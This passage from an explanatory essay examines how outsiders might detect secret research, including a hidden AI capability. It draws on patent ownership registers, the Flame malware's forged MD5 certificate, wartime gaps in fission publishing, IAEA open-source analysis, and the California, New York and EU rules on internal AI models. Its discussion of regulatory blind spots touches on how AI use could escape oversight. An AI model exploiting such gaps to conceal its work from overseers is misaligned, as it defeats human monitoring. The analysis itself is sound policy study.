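The beneficial owner of a patent is the person or company that ultimately controls it or profits from it, whatever name is on the register. If the law had required Intellectual Ventures to declare itself the beneficial owner of its patents, Ewing and Feldman could have replaced much of their four years of work with a search of a public database.

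Such a register would also help people who had no suspect. They could sort patents by ultimate owner and look for a company that had suddenly obtained many important ones in unrelated fields. A firm that buys patents would look similar, but assignment records would usually show that other people had filed and owned them before the firm did. A company that had filed all of them itself through shells would be much more unusual, and worth questioning.

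In January 2014 the Patent Office proposed requiring applicants and patent holders to name the "attributable owner", including any ultimate parent company, but it never adopted the rule. General company registers do not provide this information either. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from a 2021 legal requirement to report their beneficial owners. Even before the exemption, those reports were not public.

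Businesses have reasonable objections to disclosure. A seller may raise the price if it learns that a rich company is behind an offer, and competitors can infer a company's plans from what it buys. Myhrvold defended Intellectual Ventures' secrecy by comparing it to Warren Buffett's refusal to disclose investment plans. An inventor with one patent would have to file the same forms as a company with thousands. Penalties are also hard to set, because a small fine would not deter a large company, while cancelling patents over late paperwork could ruin a small one.

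Companies could file the information confidentially with an oversight body, which would meet most of the commercial objections. But this would keep the information from independent researchers like Ewing and Feldman, who uncovered the portfolio when no regulator had published it.

Some laws would be hard to enforce without ownership records. Esfandiari (2026), in *Prohibiting Adversarial Patents Act Would Limit Patent Rights of National Security-Designated Entities*, describes a bill that House Republicans introduced in 2026 to stop organisations on national security watchlists from receiving or enforcing US patents. The bill does not require patent owners to be disclosed, and a listed organisation could try to avoid it by using a shell company with no visible tie to it.

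How much a register revealed about a hidden AI would depend on how it defined an owner. A definition that covered only legal title and parent companies would miss a deal like Digimarc's. To catch such deals, it would have to include anyone with an exclusive licence, a share of the income or the power to decide whom to sue. It would still miss an operator that gave inventions away, or a state that wanted its own industries to have them.

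A separate question on the application about who or what supplied the main idea would cover those cases. Applicants would risk more by lying than they would in a scientific paper, because a court can refuse to enforce a patent if its owner deliberately misled the Patent Office about something material. But they could also lose the patent by answering honestly, since only a person can be an inventor. Applicants would probably answer more truthfully if Congress first clarified what protection, if any, an invention can have when a machine supplied the idea.

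## The Flame malware: inferring secret research from one product

Intelligence agencies keep their codebreaking research secret, but they sometimes use it in software that other people can find. In May 2012, Iran's computer emergency team and two security laboratories, Kaspersky Lab and CrySyS Lab, discovered an espionage program called Flame, which had infected computers in the Middle East, especially Iran. Flame came with a forged Microsoft certificate. Marc Stevens, a cryptanalyst at the Dutch research institute CWI, showed from that certificate alone that someone had developed an unpublished attack.

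### How Flame forged a certificate

MD5, a hash function Ron Rivest designed in 1991, turns a file of any length into a string of 128 bits called a hash. There are far more possible files than hashes, so some files must share one. Two different files with the same hash are called a collision, and a hash function is secure only if nobody can find one in practice. Otherwise, a company that published a hash to prove when it made a discovery could prepare two documents with that hash and decide later which to reveal.

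Digital signatures have the same weakness, because a signature covers a file's hash rather than the file itself. Flame's makers prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash. One looked harmless, and a Microsoft licensing service signed it. The makers then attached the signature to the other certificate, which let them sign software as though it came from Microsoft. On a local network, an infected computer posed as the Windows Update server and sent the other machines a patch that installed Flame. Windows accepted the patch because its signature was valid.

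Researchers already knew that MD5 was unsafe. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published the first collisions in 2004, but the two files had to be identical except for some random-looking bits. Stevens and others later removed that restriction with the chosen-prefix collision, which lets the attacker start with any two texts. According to Fillinger and Stevens (2015), *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, Microsoft had been moving away from MD5 since at least 2008 but had overlooked the licensing service.

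### Recovering the method from one file

MD5 reads a file in blocks, and each block changes a 128-bit running value. Two certificates that begin differently have different running values. The attacker first tries short fillers until the two values differ only in ways that the next stage can handle. The attacker then adds calculated pairs of blocks, one block to each file, and each pair cancels part of the remaining difference. Once the difference is zero, the hashes will match as long as the rest of the two files is identical.

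The harmless certificate was lost, so investigators had only the one from Flame. Stevens still recovered the part of the lost certificate that produced the collision, using a technique he described in *Counter-cryptanalysis* (2013). Collision attacks on MD5 rely on a few particular differences between the two blocks of a pair. Stevens could therefore take a block from Flame's certificate, guess how its missing partner differed, and calculate whether the two would collide. An ordinary file would practically never pass this check, so a pass revealed the missing block and showed that someone had built a collision.

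Stevens recovered four pairs of blocks this way and could follow how the differences between them spread and cancelled at each step. The differences did not match any published chosen-prefix attack, including his own, which had been public since June 2009 and which, according to CWI, he had initially assumed Flame used. Flame's makers had built a new variant from Wang's older work. Stevens could rule out the obvious innocent explanation, shared public software, because he knew the public methods in detail and had developed several of them. For a group of similar papers, the equivalent explanation would be a shared public model.

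Fillinger and Stevens later reconstructed much of the attack from the same four pairs. The first two pairs removed one part of the difference and let another part change at random, and the last two removed what was left. This method required less computation than Stevens had first thought, because he had assumed that each pair aimed at one fixed result.

Researchers could not recover every detail of the attack. MD5 attacks use shortcuts called tunnels, and a tunnel with k free positions turns one partial solution into 2^k. The attack's four blocks had 7, 13, 10 and 9 free positions. Ignoring tunnels would have given about 4 per block, and the maximum was 17 or 18. Stevens had suggested that the makers used free positions when they happened to occur, but that would give only about 7 per block. Deliberately creating some would give between 9 and 11, which fits better. Fillinger conceded in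 his master's thesis, *Reconstructing the Cryptanalytic Attack behind the Flame Malware* (2013), that nobody could test this explanation conclusively with only one sample.

### What the attack revealed about its makers

Fillinger and Stevens estimated the cost by counting how often the attacker would have to run MD5's basic calculation.

| Method | MD5 calculations | Cost relative to the published attack |
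|---|---|---|
| Published chosen-prefix attack | 2^44.55 | 1 |
| Flame's method with the best possible settings | 2^46.6 | 4 |
| Flame's method with the settings that fit best | 2^49.3 | 27 |
| Search without any shortcut | 2^64.85 | 1.3 million |

The best-fitting version would take about 40,000 hours on one processor core, or three days on 560 cores. Fillinger and Stevens considered that amount of computation large but not unreasonable, even for an academic group. But Flame's makers probably needed many attempts because they had to predict details that Microsoft's server would put in the certificate.

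These figures changed the assessment of who could have designed the attack. In 2012 Stevens said that the design required "world-class cryptanalysis". Three years later, he and Fillinger still thought it had taken significant expertise, but they found "no indications at all of superior techniques", and several parts were worse than published methods. The attack was new to outsiders but no better than their own methods. If the same were true of an AI result, experts might see that the method was unfamiliar and wrongly conclude that its owner was far ahead.

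An anonymous reviewer of their paper tried to estimate the resources of Flame's makers from the effort they had spent. If the makers had had enough computing power to run the search without shortcuts, about 1.9 billion core-hours, they would not have needed to design a new variant. So they probably didn't have that much computing power. But using the free software for the published attack, available since mid-2009, would also have saved them the effort. They may have built their own version before then. Flame was active by 2010 and possibly by 2007, and the recovered blocks do not show when the method was invented.

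It's also unclear whether this was the best attack the makers had. Fillinger and Stevens doubt that the makers held back better techniques, because nobody had yet shown publicly that a single file could reveal so much. The cryptographer Matt Blaze, quoted by Network Computing in 2012, expected intelligence agencies to be very reluctant to expose a new technique by putting it in malware. If Blaze is right, an agency with a stronger attack might have saved it for a more valuable target. The certificate therefore shows that its makers could do at least this much, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they could do more.

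The mathematics did not identify Flame's makers either. Blaze took the unpublished cryptanalysis as further evidence that a large state was responsible, though the later cost estimate weakens that argument. Malware experts were nearly certain that some state was behind it. The best report on which one came from The Washington Post, whose unnamed sources described a joint American and Israeli operation.

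### Two secrets that outsiders did not establish

In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), with advice from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The US government adopted it in 1977 and published the whole algorithm, including eight tables that scramble the data. Each table turns six bits into four. The reasons for the particular numbers in the tables remained secret.

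Outsiders could see that the numbers were not random. In every table, changing any one input bit changes at least two output bits. If IBM had filled a table at random, each pair of inputs that differ in one bit would have had an 11 in 16 chance of meeting this condition. There are 192 such pairs, so the chance that all of them would meet it is (11/16)^192, or less than 1 in 10^31. Martin Hellman and colleagues at Stanford examined the cipher in 1976 and found some structure that seemed meant to strengthen it and some that seemed to weaken it. Many people suspected that the NSA had planted a secret way in.

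The explanation became clear only after Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis in 1990. Their method follows how a small difference between two messages spreads through a cipher, much as Stevens later followed differences through MD5. It broke several other ciphers easily, but breaking full DES still required about 2^47 messages of the attacker's choosing. Biham and Shamir found that changing the tables usually made DES much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith confirmed that he and the rest of IBM's team had known the attack by 1974 and had designed the tables, whose structure had looked suspicious, to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept their reasons secret to avoid revealing the technique.

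Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, kept a larger discovery, public-key cryptography, secret without leaving any public trace. This method lets anyone encrypt a message with a key the recipient has published, but only the recipient can decrypt it. James Ellis of GCHQ showed in 1970 that this was possible. Clifford Cocks found a practical scheme in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Hellman published the idea in 1976 with a scheme like Williamson's, and Rivest, Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed in 1977 with one like Cocks's. Diffie heard rumours of the earlier work and visited Ellis in 1982, but Ellis told him almost nothing, and GCHQ disclosed the work only in 1997. Outsiders had no GCHQ product to examine, and they could already trace the published work fully to the people who published it.

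### When an unknown method shows

To discover an unknown method, outsiders need a product made with it and enough knowledge of the open literature to see that no published method would explain the product. Flame met both conditions, but with GCHQ's work, outsiders had no product to examine. DES met both to some extent, since experts had its tables and could not explain them. They guessed wrong about the tables' purpose because the hidden idea was too far from anything they knew, whereas Flame's attack closely resembled Stevens's own.

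The product must also retain some trace of the method. An MD5 collision does, because the special blocks remain in the file. But an attacker who calculated someone's private key from the public one could sign documents exactly as the owner would, and the owner would probably suspect that somebody had stolen the key. If the attacker used the key only to read messages, there would be no forged document to find.

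Published research meets the first condition automatically, and experts in each field know its literature. But a new method, which is suspicious in malware, is normal in a research paper. An investigator looking for a hidden AI would need something odder, such as a paper that depends on several difficult steps nobody had published. Even that has an ordinary explanation, because researchers often have years of unpublished notes, as Vassilevska Williams and Akmal did.

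### The encryption warnings of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the NSA, the White House cyber office, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly warned that American "SI companies" had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use". (SI, for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.) The agencies did not describe the discoveries or name any company or algorithm, and they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Separately, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. Edoardo Persichetti, a researcher in mathematical cryptography, told Paoletto that such a warning was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

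Two days earlier, Anthropic had published AI results on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards, so it was unclear at first whether the agencies meant those. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said on December 3 that the discovery was separate. He called it new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice work. His agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

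On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the companies involved. They said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the US government (Anthropic, 2026). This confirmed a December 3 report in the Financial Times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). The companies still did not name an algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

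Without a product to examine, outsiders studied the wording of the warnings. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, drew the most detailed conclusions. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he wrote that the problem was probably in 256-bit elliptic curves, a kind of cryptography that protects much of the web. Garrett (2026) was more cautious in *What do we do with keys?*, pointing out that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one out doesn't mean it is insecure.

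| Clue in the official documents | Valsorda's inference | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Operators should check for curves other than P-384 and P-521 | 256-bit curves are broken or much weaker than people thought | The NSA's approved lists already excluded them |
| RSA, an older method, is acceptable as a stopgap | RSA may be safe for now | RSA was already on an approved list |
| The NSA accepts a mix of old and new encryption that it used to advise against | The change is very urgent | The mix is widely available, and the quantum threat may be reason enough |
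| The agencies mention no progress in quantum computers | The attack works on ordinary computers | Such progress could be secret too |

Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, stress that the NSA did not describe any of the listed algorithms as broken or weakened. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected several other hints from people who may have known more. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a "reliable source" that P-256, a common 256-bit curve, was broken. Readers can't tell whether that source had seen the findings or had reasoned from the same documents as Valsorda, so the two reports may be one piece of evidence.

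"Broken" can also describe attacks of very different strengths. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps. An attack that took 2^100 steps would be 268 million times faster, and cryptographers would call the curve broken, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to finish it. int08h (2026), in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, agrees with Valsorda about the curve but admits having no idea how badly it is broken.

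The companies' plans may be better evidence of how serious they think the problem is. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to replace their encryption over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. That is a lot of work to do for show, though the government's request may have influenced them. Britain's agency, however, kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems.

We don't know whether the two companies found the same weakness. If they did, the case would resemble the twin refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and knowing when each company made its discovery would help outsiders judge how independent the two were. If the companies published hashes of their findings now, using a newer function than MD5, they could at least prove later what each had found by the time it published.

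Outsiders also can't tell whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. The companies say the weaknesses have always existed, so an agency could have found them years ago. The DES and GCHQ cases show that agencies can keep such knowledge secret for decades. Soghoian thinks only people with access to classified information could answer the question.

The public knows about these discoveries only because the companies reported them and the government decided to issue a warning. Future ones may be harder to learn about. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on December 6 that the NSA had already stopped the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed requiring security clearances and a "first look" at findings if the work continues. These rules would let the agency control a discovery before anyone outside the company had heard of it, whereas a patent secrecy order applies only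 after someone files an application.

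## Missing papers on nuclear fission: noticing what is not published

When researchers move to secret work, their papers stop appearing, and a reader who knows the field may notice. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov) wrote to Joseph Stalin that Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and that this pointed to a secret bomb project. He was right about the Americans and the British. Unlike the cryptanalysts who studied Flame, he had no product of the secret work to examine.

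### What Flyorov found in the journals

In 1940 Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered spontaneous fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits without a neutron hitting it. The American journal *Physical Review* printed their short note that July. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Flyorov trained as an engineer for bomber aircraft. Early in 1942 his unit was in Voronezh, where he searched the university library's foreign physics journals for reactions to the note. He found none, and no other new work on fission. The best-known nuclear physicists were not publishing on other subjects either.

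The missing names were a better clue than the missing topic. Physicists who lose interest in a subject usually start publishing on another, but these physicists had stopped publishing altogether.

The Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, describes the gap as two years without any papers on fission from England, the United States or Germany. This slightly overstates the gap. Flyorov's note had appeared in America less than two years before his letter. Germany also had a secret uranium project, but Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, who had discovered fission in 1938, continued to publish on fission products from Berlin during the war. A reader who looked only for a halt in publication could have missed the German project.

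Flyorov first wrote to Igor Kurchatov, his former supervisor, with pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When Kurchatov did not reply, Flyorov turned to Stalin, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. He warned that once the West had a bomb, there would be no time to decide who was to blame for the Soviet Union abandoning the work.

### Why the papers stopped

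The effort to keep fission research out of print began with physicists themselves. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, heard about fission in New York in January 1939 and soon began asking colleagues to keep their results on it private. According to Physics Today (1976), British scientists had earlier found Szilard's wish for secrecy alien, and even those who worried most about the uses of their discoveries thought that secrecy would pervert science. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris declined Szilard's request and in the spring of 1939 published evidence that each fission releases more than one neutron, which a chain reaction needs.

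In 1940, American physicists changed their minds and began withholding papers on fission. That June, *Physical Review* published the discovery of element 93, a step on the way to plutonium, and British physicists protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had meanwhile been organising a committee to which journal editors would send papers on fission. If the committee thought a paper was sensitive, it asked the authors to postpone publication. No law required them to agree. The journals kept a record of the date each paper arrived, so the authors could still claim priority later. In January 1941, *Physical Review* received a paper on the discovery of plutonium, which it published in 1946.

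The physicists therefore stopped publishing before there was a bomb project to hide. President Roosevelt did not tell his science adviser to explore a bomb until October 1941. Someone who noticed the missing papers in early 1941 and concluded that the Americans were building a bomb would have been wrong, because the physicists were withholding papers only as a precaution.

One paper that did appear suggests that physicists had reason to be cautious about publishing. Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, wondered whether to publish a method for calculating the critical mass, the amount of material that a chain reaction needs, before deciding to do so. He and Otto Frisch later used the method to show that a bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons. In 1941 two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used the same paper to arrive at a figure of 10 kilograms.

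### Did the letter matter?

Flyorov's letter to Stalin probably had little effect. According to the museum, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, and a reviewer in The New York Review of Books doubted that it would have made a difference by itself. Some Russian writers give more credit to a similar letter that Flyorov sent to Sergei Kaftanov, the official in charge of wartime science, who confirmed receiving it.

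Soviet spies already knew far more than Flyorov could infer. The historian David Holloway discussed their reports in a 2018 interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History (*David Holloway’s Interview*). In October 1941 the Soviet government received a copy of the MAUD report, in which a committee of British physicists concluded that a bomb was possible. The report gave the amount of enriched uranium needed (25 pounds), a method of producing it and a rough timetable. The government did not act on it. German troops were approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the intelligence services, suspected that the British were feeding him false information.

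Stalin then received separate information about German work on a bomb by a different route. On September 28, 1942, he signed an order to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. According to *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a review of Holloway's book, Beria had first drawn Stalin's attention to the British and American plans early in 1942. If so, Stalin may have known the letter's main point before Flyorov wrote it.

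Still, Flyorov's inference and the MAUD report came from unrelated sources, and each made the other more believable. Beria had been worried about a trap. A British spy could have passed on a forged report, but getting dozens of American physicists to stop publishing would have been much harder. There is no sign that anyone in Moscow made this connection.

The Soviet project later had a hidden source too: spies' reports, which went to Kurchatov, who ran the science. He could not tell most of his staff where the information came from, and although they were excellent physicists who worked with the results every day, they did not identify the source. Some assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems. Others admired Kurchatov's intuition, which, according to Holloway, often rested on intelligence. Because the staff could not cite the answers, they had to redo the work, and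 many believed until the end of the Soviet Union that the results were entirely their own.

### The chance of a silent year

Flyorov judged by eye that the gap was too large to be an accident. The simplest way to put a number on such a judgement is to assume that a group publishes at a steady average rate r, with each paper appearing at a random time. The chance of seeing no papers during a period t is then

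e^(−rt).

A group that publishes 12 papers a year averages one a month, so the probability that it publishes nothing in a given month is e^(−1), or about 0.37. In a typical year, the group will have four or five months without a paper. The probability that it publishes nothing all year is e^(−12), or about one in 163,000.

| Papers a year | Silent month | Silent three months | Silent year |
|---|---|---|---|
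| 2 | 85% | 61% | 14% |
| 4 | 72% | 37% | 1.8% |
| 12 | 37% | 5% | 0.0006% |

A lack of new papers is informative only for groups that usually publish a lot. If someone watched 1,000 groups that each averaged four papers a year, about 18 would publish nothing in any given year by chance.

The figure for the busiest groups is less decisive than it looks because it assumes that groups publish at a steady rate, which they almost never do. Their papers come in batches, after a conference or at the end of a grant. If the 12 papers normally arrived as three batches of four, and the batches came at random times, the chance of a silent year would be e^(−3), or 5%, which is 8,000 times higher. Groups also stop publishing for good because the leader takes a job elsewhere, the money runs out, the project ends, or a new employer wants to approve every paper first.

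Suppose, for illustration, that one group in 1,000 moves to secret work in a given year and stops publishing. If the only other cause of a silent year were chance, with a probability of one in 163,000, then 99% of the silent groups would be doing secret work. If 5% of groups also fell silent each year for ordinary reasons, that share would drop to about 2%. The original calculation correctly ruled out chance, but the main alternative to secret work was always that a group had stopped publishing for ordinary reasons.

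Flyorov had better evidence than the silence of one group, since many groups in different places had stopped publishing at about the same time. Job changes and finished grants could hardly explain that. But a shared cause could, and the war was an obvious one in 1942. It had taken physicists away from their normal research, and many Americans had gone to work on radar.

The same inference could have failed badly if applied to the Soviet Union. Soviet nuclear research had largely stopped in 1941, when most physicists moved to war work, and the invasion kept one of Zeldovich and Khariton's papers on chain reactions out of print. An American who read Soviet journals in early 1942 and reasoned as Flyorov did would have concluded that Stalin already had a secret bomb project, but he did not order one until that September.

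Gaps also show up late, because a paper often appears many months after the work is finished. A group that has moved to something secret can keep publishing old results in the meantime. A gap also doesn't show how far the secret work has progressed. In April 1942 nobody had yet achieved a chain reaction, but the journals would have looked the same if the Americans had been a month from a bomb.

### How nuclear inspectors use scientific papers

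The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) routinely reads the scientific literature to help check that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Under safeguards agreements, each state declares its nuclear material and facilities. The agency compares these declarations with what its inspectors find and with outside information, including scientific papers, satellite images, trade data and news reports.

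Published papers are most useful to nuclear inspectors for finding work that a state has not declared. Inspectors can count the uranium in a declared store, but they need a reason to look anywhere else. *Open Source Analysis in support to the identification of possible undeclared nuclear activities* (Pabian, Renda and Cojazzi, 2018) argues that open sources could become the main way of finding undeclared activities, which has always been the hardest part of an inspector's job.

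*Technical Publications As Indicators For Nuclear Fuel Cycle Declarable Activities* (El Gebaly, Schuler and colleagues, 2014) explains how IAEA analysts use papers and patents to work out what technology a state has and who works with whom, and then check whether the state's declarations are complete. They tried link analysis software, which draws connections between records, on several databases of papers and on patents from around the world. *IAEA, PNNL Discuss Analytical Models for Nonproliferation* (Tabirian, 2015) reports that an analyst told a 2015 meeting that the agency takes details such as author, title and affiliation from technical papers. If a physicist at a declared reactor began to write papers with chemists at an institute missing from the declaration, the agency would have a reason to ask about the link.

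El Gebaly and colleagues regard patents as an early sign because companies often file them before they publish anything else. But applications usually become public only after 18 months, which reduces this advantage.

A case in Egypt shows the whole sequence. According to the Arms Control Association, the IAEA first found signs of undeclared nuclear activities in open documents by current and former officials of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority. The agency raised the matter with Egypt in September 2004 and then carried out several inspections. Goldschmidt (2009), who headed the agency's safeguards department at the time, writes that Egypt's unreported materials and activities included 67 kg of imported uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kg of uranium metal, some fuel rods enriched to 10%, and experiments irradiating uranium and thorium. Egypt answered that it had interpreted its obligations differently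 and that all its work was peaceful. It had no plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium.

The documents raised a question that they could not have settled, and inspectors with a right of access found the answer. The IAEA (2014) wrote that accounting for nuclear material, and verifying the accounts in the field, would remain at the core of safeguards.

The Egyptian clue was also the reverse of Flyorov's, since Egypt's officials had published something that did not fit the declaration. A published paper is much easier to follow up than missing papers because it names people, a laboratory and an experiment. No publicly known IAEA case seems to have begun with missing papers.

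Even with inspectors, the agency finds it hard to establish that a state is hiding nothing. In 2024, 137 states had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of them. It was still evaluating whether 61 others had undeclared material or activity.

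### Publication networks as a measure of capability

Some researchers have hoped to learn more from the literature than where inspectors should look. In *Analyzing scientific networks for nuclear capabilities assessment*, Kas, Khadka and colleagues (2012) proposed that scientific networks could indicate which countries are able to develop nuclear weapons and how those countries relate to one another. In a simple network of this kind, two countries are linked if their researchers have written papers together. A country with many strong links to experienced nuclear states has probably learned from them.

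This is a reasonable way to measure expertise, but expertise is too weakly linked to weapons for the measure to identify a secret programme. Japan and Germany have long published a great deal of nuclear research and have no nuclear weapons, while North Korea publishes very little and has tested them six times. A fair test of any such measure would be to apply it to papers published before the known secret programmes were exposed, then count how many of those programmes it identifies and how many innocent countries it wrongly flags.

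A state that knows about these methods can also mislead the analysts who use them. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, a paper for an IAEA symposium, warns that false or misleading scientific literature could compromise the analysis. A state could also avoid a suspicious gap without publishing anything false, by keeping a few physicists writing routine papers.

### Do AI companies publish less?

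*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides the best count so far. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies and six American universities. Credit for papers from several institutions is divided by number of authors. The paper found some evidence that public research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Press reports had suggested that DeepMind was holding papers back for competitive reasons. Strauss and colleagues think the decline probably also came from DeepMind changing from a pure research laboratory to the home of Gemini, Google's main AI product.

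Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published noticeably less in 2024, and they had no product to protect, so part of the fall must have another cause. The search may account for some of it, because it relied on terms such as "language model" and "transformer" in the title or abstract, and the terms researchers use change over time. Papers from late 2024 may also have been slow to reach the database.

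OpenAI accounted for 64 of the papers in just over five years, or about 12 a year, the same rate as in the example above. By the same calculation, the chance of OpenAI publishing nothing for a year would be one in 163,000. In practice, a decision by its managers to publish less would be enough to cause such a year.

No similar count seems to exist for 2026, but a different measure also points to growing secrecy. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) examined AI models that anyone can download from Hugging Face. The share of downloads that went to models with disclosed training data fell from more than 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Because the figure counts downloads, a few very popular models could have changed it a lot. But even developers who give their models away have become less willing to explain how they made them.

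Commercial secrecy of this kind makes a clue like Flyorov's much less valuable. Physicists in the 1930s published nearly everything, so it was strange when they stopped. AI companies have ordinary reasons to keep results private, including competitors and lawsuits. Suppose a company with a hidden capability would certainly publish less. If one in twenty companies without one also published less that year for business reasons, a drop in a company's publishing would multiply the odds that it had a hidden capability by 20. If half of them did, the drop would only double the odds.

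People also often move between universities and companies, as Strauss and colleagues note. A professor who stops publishing after joining an AI company may be doing secret research or working on a product.

A hidden source might leave no gap in the literature if it worked in fields where its owner had never published. If an AI company's internal model began to design drugs, nobody would notice a lack of chemistry papers from the company, because the company had never written any. The outside groups that received the designs would publish more than before.

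A company's silence would be more telling on a narrow subject where it had recently published a lot and had no commercial reason to stop. Cryptography might have been such a subject after Anthropic's lattice papers of November 2026, but the NSA has reportedly halted the companies' AI research on it. If they publish nothing on codebreaking in 2027, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the work has stopped or continued in secret, unless someone has the power to inspect the companies.

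## What oversight bodies can see of AI used inside companies

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that give officials some information about companies' internal AI models. The laws deal with catastrophic risk, and none requires companies to report which theorems, drugs or inventions a model has produced. Officials could therefore receive every required report and still not know that one company's model had produced a run of discoveries published under other people's names.

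### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, enacted on September 29, 2025, has some of the most explicit rules on internal use. Its main duties apply to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

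Such a company must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk, including risk from its own use of its models. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule and tells the Office.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. It must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A model that proved twenty theorems and designed twenty drugs would pose none of these risks by doing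 so, and an honest summary could omit all of these results. Even the weaknesses in encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026 would seem to count only if a model might exploit them without human oversight.

California requires companies to publish a separate report when they deploy a new model, but it defines "deploy" as making the model itself available to others. In the 3SUM case, Anthropic gave Alman and Vassilevska Williams an algorithm but not the internal model that had found it, so it had not deployed that model under California's definition.

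The public sees even less than the Office does. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the internal-use summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the Office must publish an annual report with combined, anonymous information about safety incidents. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, legislators dropped internal-use assessments from the public disclosures and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to have these duties.

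Companies also write their own frameworks, and critics disagree with the companies about how strict the frameworks should be. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding rules on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

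When a company redacts a document that the law requires it to publish, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. These records could help an investigator. A similar rule for a model's outputs would preserve evidence that companies are now free to delete.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, closely resembles California's SB 53. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the two laws with the EU's rules and a proposed US federal law as they stood in January 2026. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York also requires large developers to register with the state's Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. The register lists developers but not their internal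 models. The law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

The EU's AI Act covers internal models less directly. Its duties for general-purpose models start when a company places a model on the market. Under Recital 97, one of the Act's explanatory notes, this includes building its own model into an AI system and putting that system into service, which can mean supplying it for the company's "own use". Internal models usually need tools and connections to company systems, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act covers most internal models in working use.

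That conclusion may not hold, because the same recital exempts a company's own model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model used quietly on open problems in mathematics might be exempt. If its results went to outside authors, lawyers could argue about whether the process was still purely internal.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
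|---|---|---|---|
| Main report on internal use | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | High-level description of safety processes |
| Timing | Every three months, or on another schedule the company sets | Every three months | Updates when capabilities change materially |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Reports required throughout the model's life |
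| Duty to list research results | None | None | None |

The Code of Practice in the last column sets out how companies that sign it can comply with the Act. It requires a detailed report on a model's capabilities when a company places the model on the market. If internal use counts as placing on the market, companies would seem to owe a detailed report on internal models too, but Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the high-level description. Even a detailed report would cover systemic risks and what the model could do, without showing which published papers it had contributed to.

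### The dispute over research

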